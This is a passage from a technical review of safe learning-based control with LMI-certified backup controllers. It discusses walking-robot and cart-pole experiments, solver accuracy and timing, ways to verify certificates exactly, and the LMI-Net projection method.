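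The tests showed no violations, but the mixing formula does not guarantee this result. The parameter p, which determines how late the safe command comes in, could be as high as 25. At p = 25, the safe command gets half the weight only when less than 3 percent of the safety margin remains, so the mixture is almost a hard switch. In the one-state plant, p = 5 was already too high to protect against a network that always pushes outward. The learned policies must have avoided such behaviour, or the monitor must have handed full control to the gain in time.

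Cao and colleagues repeated the cart-pole task on a physical device. A small computer on the device sent 50 commands per second, while a separate workstation updated the policy. In three runs, the policy improved without unsafe behaviour and relied less and less on the safe controller.

Esmaeili and colleagues, who also blend a learned and a safe controller, tested their method in only one simulation. It used the two-state plant that a single linear gain can keep within its limits when there is no noise, so it does not show how the method performs on a plant that is harder to control or has more states.

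### Tests on a walking robot

The physical tests used a Unitree A1, an earlier four-legged robot. In 2024, Cao and colleagues trained a residual policy in simulation to make the robot walk at 0.6 metres per second with its body 0.24 metres above the ground. They added random delays and forces during training to prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and the robot. They then ran the robot at 0.35 metres per second in 15-second episodes.

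The design allowed the forward speed to deviate from its target by up to 0.35 metres per second and the height by up to 0.12 metres. It also limited the yaw angle and yaw rate (how far and how fast the body turns to the side). The lower target speed did not in itself make the task unsafe, because a robot that kept walking at 0.6 metres per second would have been 0.25 metres per second above the target, which is within the limit.

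Cao and colleagues compared the trained policy without further learning, the same policy after 20 episodes of learning on the robot without a backup, and the full design in its first episode. Only the full design kept the robot safe. The second version had the advantage of five minutes of practice on the real robot, so the result supports the backup more strongly than a comparison after equal practice would have. The published trajectories for the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th episodes show the height and forward speed within their limits, but omit the yaw angle and yaw rate. When the researchers switched the backup off in the 20th episode, the robot still walked safely.

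Mao and colleagues repeated this comparison in 2025 with their new backup, using the same two speeds and episode length. They dropped the limits on yaw and widened the limit on the speed deviation from 0.35 to 0.6 metres per second, which allowed the robot to move at anything from 0.25 metres per second backwards to 0.95 forwards. Again, the full design stayed within its limits, while the policies without a backup violated them. After 20 episodes, the learned policy also walked safely with the backup switched off.

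They then exposed the robot to disturbances that had not occurred in training, in three combinations:

- random errors in the learned policy's commands, and a load of about 1.8 kilograms dropped on its back
- random errors, a kick, and a fault in which the robot's computer stopped responding in time
- random errors and a sudden push from the side

The robot stayed safe in all three. The load was substantial, about 15 percent of the A1's weight of roughly 12 kilograms. The random errors tested the backup less than the other disturbances did, because Mao and colleagues added them to the learned policy's commands. The errors could therefore trigger the backup but did not disturb the backup's commands.

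These tests show that a learned policy combined with a backup can work on a real machine, with sensor noise, delays and contact with the ground that no linear model describes. They do not confirm the patch theorem, because the printed settings for the A1 violate its inequalities. The robot may have stayed safe because the gains were good, or because the actual disturbances were milder than the worst case.

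### Commands, trials and research teams

The main guarantee of the action LMI is that every command sent to the plant lies in the certified action set, u′T⁻¹u ≤ 1. None of the papers on backup controllers appears to check this directly in experiments. The robot results are trajectories, reward curves and videos, and the violation counts for the smooth mixture concern the state.

Such a check would take little effort. At 30 commands per second, a 15-second episode produces 450 commands. For each one, the program could record u′T⁻¹u to check whether the backup's commands respected their bound, V to check whether the state stayed in the ellipsoid, and the estimated mismatch h′Ph to check whether the assumption behind the proof was true.

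For the A1, the bound would still not limit the motor torques. The commands are desired body accelerations, which a lower-level controller converts into joint torques. A desired acceleration within the action box could require more torque than a motor can deliver, for example when one foot slips and the other legs carry the load. To protect the motors, an engineer would have to limit the torques separately or include the conversion in the model.

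The small number of trials is a further limit. If a system fails with probability p in each run, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, an observer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that p is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This bound is 63 percent for three successful runs, 45 percent for five, and 6 percent for 50. A robot would need 299 runs without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 percent. Mao and colleagues describe a single demonstration for each combination of disturbances, and neither robot paper gives a number of repeated trials. The 20 learning episodes do not count as 20 independent trials because the policy changed between episodes.

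The tests on physical plants are also not independent of each other. Mao, Yihao Cai and Lui Sha wrote the 2025 paper and co-wrote the 2024 paper with its first author, Hongpeng Cao, who helped with the 2025 robot test. The 2024 and 2025 tests both used the A1 and the same published software. Cao, Sha and Marco Caccamo, another co-author of the 2024 paper, also co-wrote the 2026 paper with the physical cart and pole. Donti and Esmaeili belong to separate groups but tested their methods only in simulation.

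## Measurements of the solvers

A designer obtains a gain F and a Lyapunov matrix P by entering the LMIs into a solver, which returns two arrays of numbers. If the solver is fast enough, a backup controller can compute its gain while the plant is running. The designer can also turn the numbers into a proof if they are accurate enough.

### Modeling languages and solvers

The software has two layers, a modeling language on top of a solver. The designer writes the constraints in the modeling language almost as they appear on paper. CVX and YALMIP run in MATLAB, and CVXPY runs in Python. The modeling language collects the unknown matrix entries into one long vector, rewrites the constraints in the solver's standard form, and converts the solution back into matrices. MATLAB's LMI toolbox combines both layers. The user enters each LMI block by block, and the toolbox solves the problem itself.

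The modeling language CVXPY catches some mistakes. It rejects a problem that contains the product FQ of two unknown matrices, because it cannot establish that the problem is convex. But when CVXPY requires a matrix to be positive semidefinite, it tests only the symmetric part. If the designer forgets the transpose in one corner of the shrinkage LMI, CVXPY solves a different problem without a warning. For example, if A + BF has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), the state doubles in length at each step. With Q = I and the transpose missing, the corner blocks cancel in the symmetric part, so CVXPY accepts this unstable loop.

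Interior-point solvers, such as CVXOPT and the commercial MOSEK, add to the objective a penalty that grows without limit as any constrained matrix nears the loss of positive definiteness. They minimize the sum with Newton's method while gradually reducing the penalty's weight. This usually takes a few dozen iterations and gives relative errors of about 10⁻⁷. Each iteration solves a system of linear equations with one row per unknown. For a walking robot with ten state variables and six commands, Q has 55 unknowns, R has 60 and T has 21, so the system has only 136 rows. For a plant with 300 state variables, Q alone has 45,150 unknowns, and storing the system's matrix would take about 16 gigabytes.

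First-order solvers avoid this large system. Stanford University's list of optimization software describes one of them, SCS, as a solver for large problems. SCS alternates between solving linear equations, for which it can factor the matrix once and reuse the result, and replacing negative eigenvalues with zero. Each iteration takes little computation, but SCS may need thousands of them, and it typically stops at an error of around 10⁻⁴. SCS is closely related to the ADMM method. According to *Customized Interior-Point Methods Solver* (2025), which deals with guidance and control, ADMM converges poorly at high precision, is sensitive to ill-conditioned data and may need careful tuning beforehand.

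Both research groups that solved LMIs for walking robots had trouble with accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that SCS, the default solver, was unstable and that its accuracy varied between computers. They switched to CVXOPT, and did not see the problem with MATLAB's LMI toolbox. Earlier, in 2024, Cao and colleagues found that CVX in MATLAB solved their LMIs more consistently than the Python version. However, passing data between MATLAB and Python added delay, so they used Python on the robot and recommended MATLAB for less urgent calculations. Neither paper gives failure rates or solver settings for these comparisons, so it is unclear whether a tighter tolerance would have made SCS reliable.

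### The constraints as a program

The following pseudocode states the shrinkage LMI, the action LMI and the containment conditions, which keep the two ellipsoids within the engineer's limits.

```
known:    A, B, alpha, phi, margin eps
          state limits   |c_i' x| <= m_i
          command limits |u_j|    <= d_j
unknown:  Q (symmetric), R, T (symmetric)

W = A*Q + B*R

shrinkage:    [ alpha*Q   W'          ]
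              [ W         Q/(1+phi)   ]  >=  eps*I

action bound: [ Q   R' ]
              [ R   T  ]  >=  eps*I

containment:  c_i' * Q * c_i <= m_i^2    for every i
              T[j,j]         <= d_j^2    for every j

maximize log det Q
P = inverse(Q)
F = R*P
```

Between matrices, >= means that the difference is positive semidefinite. If the design makes no allowance for model mismatch, phi is zero.

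The objective restricts the choice of solver. CVXPY expresses log det Q with constraints that contain exponentials, which its interface to CVXOPT does not support. To use CVXOPT, a designer can maximize the trace of Q, which is linear, or drop the objective and accept any solution, as Mao and colleagues do at run time. Dropping the objective can also make the answer more robust, because an interior-point solver then tends to return a point well inside the set of solutions. Maximizing the ellipsoid moves the answer to the edge of that set, where a small error can violate a constraint.

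### Time and memory

Solvers for small computers often cannot handle LMIs. Two on the Stanford list, OSQP and ECOS, handle only quadratic programs and second-order cone programs. Mao and colleagues therefore published ECVXCONE, a solver written in C. They compared it with CVXPY on four computers, using the LMIs from their simulation of a robot on rough terrain.

| Computer | Clock | CVXPY time | ECVXCONE time | CVXPY memory | ECVXCONE memory |
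|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell XPS 8960 desktop | 5.4 GHz | 49.15 ms | 13.81 ms | 485 MB | 9.87 MB |
| GEEKOM XT 13 Pro mini PC | 4.7 GHz | 61.76 ms | 33.26 ms | 443 MB | 7.32 MB |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin | 2.2 GHz | 137.54 ms | 35.73 ms | 423 MB | 8.16 MB |
| Raspberry Pi 4 Model B | 1.5 GHz | 509.41 ms | 149.87 ms | 436 MB | 8.21 MB |

ECVXCONE was 1.9 to 3.8 times as fast as CVXPY and used about a fiftieth of the memory. Most of CVXPY's memory probably holds Python and its libraries, since a matrix with 136 rows and columns takes only about 0.15 megabytes. The comparison does not separate the effect of using C from the effect of the solver's algorithm, or the time spent translating the problem from the time spent solving it.

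The robot receives a new command every 33.3 milliseconds, which is one control period. CVXPY missed this deadline on every computer and took more than 15 periods on the Raspberry Pi. ECVXCONE took less than half a period on the desktop, finished less than 0.1 milliseconds before the deadline on the mini PC, missed it slightly on the Jetson, and took four and a half periods on the Raspberry Pi.

These figures do not show that ECVXCONE always meets the deadline on the desktop. The table gives a single time for each case, without the number of runs or the slowest time, and the slowest time determines whether the controller always meets its deadline. The mini PC's clock is only 13 percent slower than the desktop's, but ECVXCONE took 2.4 times as long on it, which suggests that times can vary for reasons other than processor speed.

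Elsewhere in the paper, Mao and colleagues say that CVXPY and MATLAB's toolbox take 10 to 40 milliseconds and that the effect of this computing time is negligible. They cite the same table, but its CVXPY times start at 49 milliseconds and it doesn't include the toolbox, which solved the LMIs in the rough-terrain experiment. The stated range matches ECVXCONE's times on the three faster computers. Cao and colleagues gave the same range in 2024 for their own LMIs, and its upper end exceeds the 33.3-millisecond control period in their cart-pole simulation.

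### Solving while the plant runs

A backup controller can be useless if the solver computes its gain too late. In the one-state example, a learned command of 0.1 takes the state from 0.2 to 0.34, and the solver starts at that point. If the solver takes longer than one period and the learned policy repeats its command in the meantime, the state moves to 0.508, beyond the safety limit of 0.5.

Cao and colleagues reduce the delay by controlling the robot in one process while another repeatedly solves the LMIs for the latest measured state. When the backup takes over, it uses the most recently computed gain instead of waiting for a new one.

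That gain is based on an older state. If each solution takes s milliseconds, the state behind the latest result is s milliseconds old when the result arrives and 2s milliseconds old just before the next one replaces it. With CVXPY on the desktop, the state is 49 to 98 milliseconds old, or up to three control periods. With ECVXCONE, it is 14 to 28 milliseconds old. Cao and colleagues write that their LMIs take the delay into account, but the printed LMIs contain no term for it, so the allowance for model mismatch has to cover the delay.

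The program can check whether an older gain is still valid. The gain comes with a patch centre x* and a matrix P, and the proof applies to the current state x if (x − x*)′P(x − x*) ≤ 1. With ten state variables, this test takes little more than a hundred multiplications. If it fails, the program needs another verified gain, such as one computed in advance.

Computing gains in advance may be practical for the robot, because its matrix A depends only on the roll, pitch and yaw angles. A grid with 20 values for each angle has 8,000 points, and at 49 milliseconds per point the desktop would finish in under seven minutes. Each gain would have to cover the angles between grid points, which adds to the mismatch. Each ellipsoid would also have to be large enough to contain the states at which the backup may take over.

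### From a feasible answer to a proof

When a solver reports a solution, the constraints hold up to its tolerance. The proof requires strict inequalities, but CVXPY accepts only non-strict ones. For example, Q = 0 and R = 0 satisfy the non-strict shrinkage LMI but define no ellipsoid. MATLAB's toolbox handles this by minimizing a number t that measures how far the constraints are from holding. The solution is strict only if t is negative, so a program has to check the sign of t before using the result.

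In CVXPY, the designer can add the margin eps from the pseudocode. If eps is larger than the solver's error, the matrix remains positive definite. The margin slightly shrinks the certified region. In the one-state plant with a gain of −0.4 and an actuator limit of 0.2, a margin of 0.001 in the action LMI reduces the certified interval from ±0.5 to ±0.493. With an interior-point solver, the margin can be a hundred times smaller, and the reduction is negligible.

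Inverting Q can magnify the solver's relative error by up to Q's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. This ratio is about 1,200 for the cart-pole matrix that Cao and colleagues print. A relative error of 10⁻⁴ in Q can therefore become an error of up to 12 percent in P, while an error of 10⁻⁷ becomes at most about 0.01 percent. This may be one reason SCS was unreliable on the robot, whose LMIs are larger. Measuring each of the cart-pole's state variables in units of its largest value in the ellipsoid lowers the condition number to about 185.

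Rounding the final matrices can also invalidate the certificate. Cao and colleagues print P to four decimal places. If P is rounded to one decimal place, V is multiplied by 0.88 in one step when only the cart's velocity is nonzero, which exceeds the permitted 0.87. The largest angular velocity in the ellipsoid also drops from 4.79 to 3.28 radians per second.

A designer should therefore check the F and P that the controller will actually use, after any rounding:

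1. Compute the eigenvalues of P and of αP − (1 + φ)(A + BF)′P(A + BF). They must all be positive.
2. For each row f of F, compute the largest command √(fP⁻¹f′) and compare it with the actuator's limit.
3. For each state limit |c′x| ≤ m, check that √(c′P⁻¹c) is at most m.
4. For a given starting state x₀, check that x₀′Px₀ is at most 1.

For the published cart-pole matrices, with φ = 0, the smallest eigenvalue of the second matrix in step 1 is about 0.002. This is small compared with the entries of P, which reach 28, but far larger than the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic, which are around 10⁻¹⁴ here.

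Exact arithmetic can turn this check into a proof. Every printed decimal is a fraction, so a program can treat the matrices as exact and eliminate one variable at a time by completing the square. The matrix is positive definite if the coefficient of every square, called a pivot, is positive. For the cart and pole, the four pivots are approximately 0.280, 0.012, 0.047 and 0.0036. The program can also use fractions to confirm the bound on the command without a square root or an inverse, because the largest command is below d exactly when d²P − f′f is positive definite. The proof is valid if the final F and P pass these checks, regardless of how the solver found them or how inaccurate it was.

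Interval arithmetic, an alternative, replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds outward at every operation, so the true value always lies between the bounds. It can also cover uncertainty in the model, such as a pole whose mass is known only to within 2 percent.

Even an exact check covers only the matrices A and B that the designer supplies. Cao and colleagues derive theirs by assuming that the rates of change stay constant during each period of 1/30 second. In the resulting model, the tilt of an uncontrolled pole grows by a factor of 1.173 per period, while the exact solution of the same linear equations gives 1.189. The certificate still holds when the exact solution replaces the approximation, since all four pivots remain positive and the smallest is about 0.0024.

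### A network that proposes solutions

If a controller has to solve similar LMIs many times, a neural network can learn to predict the solution from the plant's matrices. An ordinary network's prediction is not guaranteed to satisfy the LMIs, so *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) adds a layer that projects the prediction onto the set of solutions.

Projecting onto this set directly is difficult, so the layer introduces an additional matrix X and splits the requirement into two parts. X must equal the LMI's matrix, computed from the unknowns, and X must be positive semidefinite. Each part has a simple projection. The first is a least-squares problem with an explicit solution, and the second replaces X's negative eigenvalues with zero. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has the eigenvalues 3 and −1, and its projection has 1.5 in every entry. The layer combines the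 two projections using Douglas–Rachford splitting, which is closely related to the method in SCS.

Tang and colleagues prove that the iterations converge to a solution if one exists. After a finite number of iterations, however, only the first part holds exactly, and X may still have a slightly negative eigenvalue. The convergence guarantee therefore does not cover the output that the controller receives.

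The layer was tested on two tasks. In the first, the network finds an invariant ellipsoid for a stable plant with disturbances. In the second, it also has to find a gain for a plant that may be unstable. The baselines were the same kind of network trained only with a penalty for violating the LMI, and the solver SCS. The table gives the percentage of plants outside the training range for which the answer violated the LMI.

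| Method | Ellipsoid, slower plants | Ellipsoid, larger disturbances | Gain and ellipsoid, more unstable plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 94.4 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| LMI-Net, 500 iterations | 2.8 | 26.0 | 14.6 |
| LMI-Net, 1,000 iterations | 1.4 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| LMI-Net, 2,000 iterations | 0.0 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| LMI-Net, 4,000 iterations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| SCS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The projection eventually removed all violations in the first task. In the second, 3.4 percent remained after 4,000 iterations, although SCS found solutions for those plants. Every gain nevertheless stabilized its plant from 1,000 iterations onwards, whereas the network with only a penalty produced an unstable loop for 56.7 percent of the plants. But when the LMI fails, the ellipsoid is not a valid certificate, even if the loop is stable.

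On the more unstable plants, LMI-Net with 4,000 iterations took 2.6 milliseconds per plant, compared with 5.1 for SCS. LMI-Net could run with far fewer iterations if a program checked the eigenvalues of each answer and called SCS only when the check failed. With 500 iterations, LMI-Net takes 0.33 milliseconds and SCS has to solve 14.6 percent of the cases, so the average is about 1.1 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 when LMI-Net runs 4,000 iterations. This doesn't help a controller with a strict deadline, because in the worst case it has to wait for both solvers.

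The times may also not apply to a single plant. The network without the projection took 0.003 milliseconds per plant in one test, which suggests that the graphics processor handled many plants at once. A robot needs one answer at a time, and the iterations must run in sequence, so the robot could wait much longer than the average time per plant. The comparison with SCS is also not entirely equal. The stated goal in the second task is to minimize log det Q, which is not convex, so CVXPY must have given SCS a different objective or none. Tang and colleagues do not report how large the resulting ellipsoids were.

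All of the test plants had two state variables, and the network had to predict at most five numbers, compared with 136 for the walking robot. The matrix A was also symmetric in both tasks, which excludes even a cart with a position and a velocity, because the velocity changes the position but not the reverse. The LMIs set no limit on the commands. A designer could add the action LMI as another block without changing the method, but the projection would have to satisfy a larger matrix inequality, and the published tests do not show how many iterations that would take.
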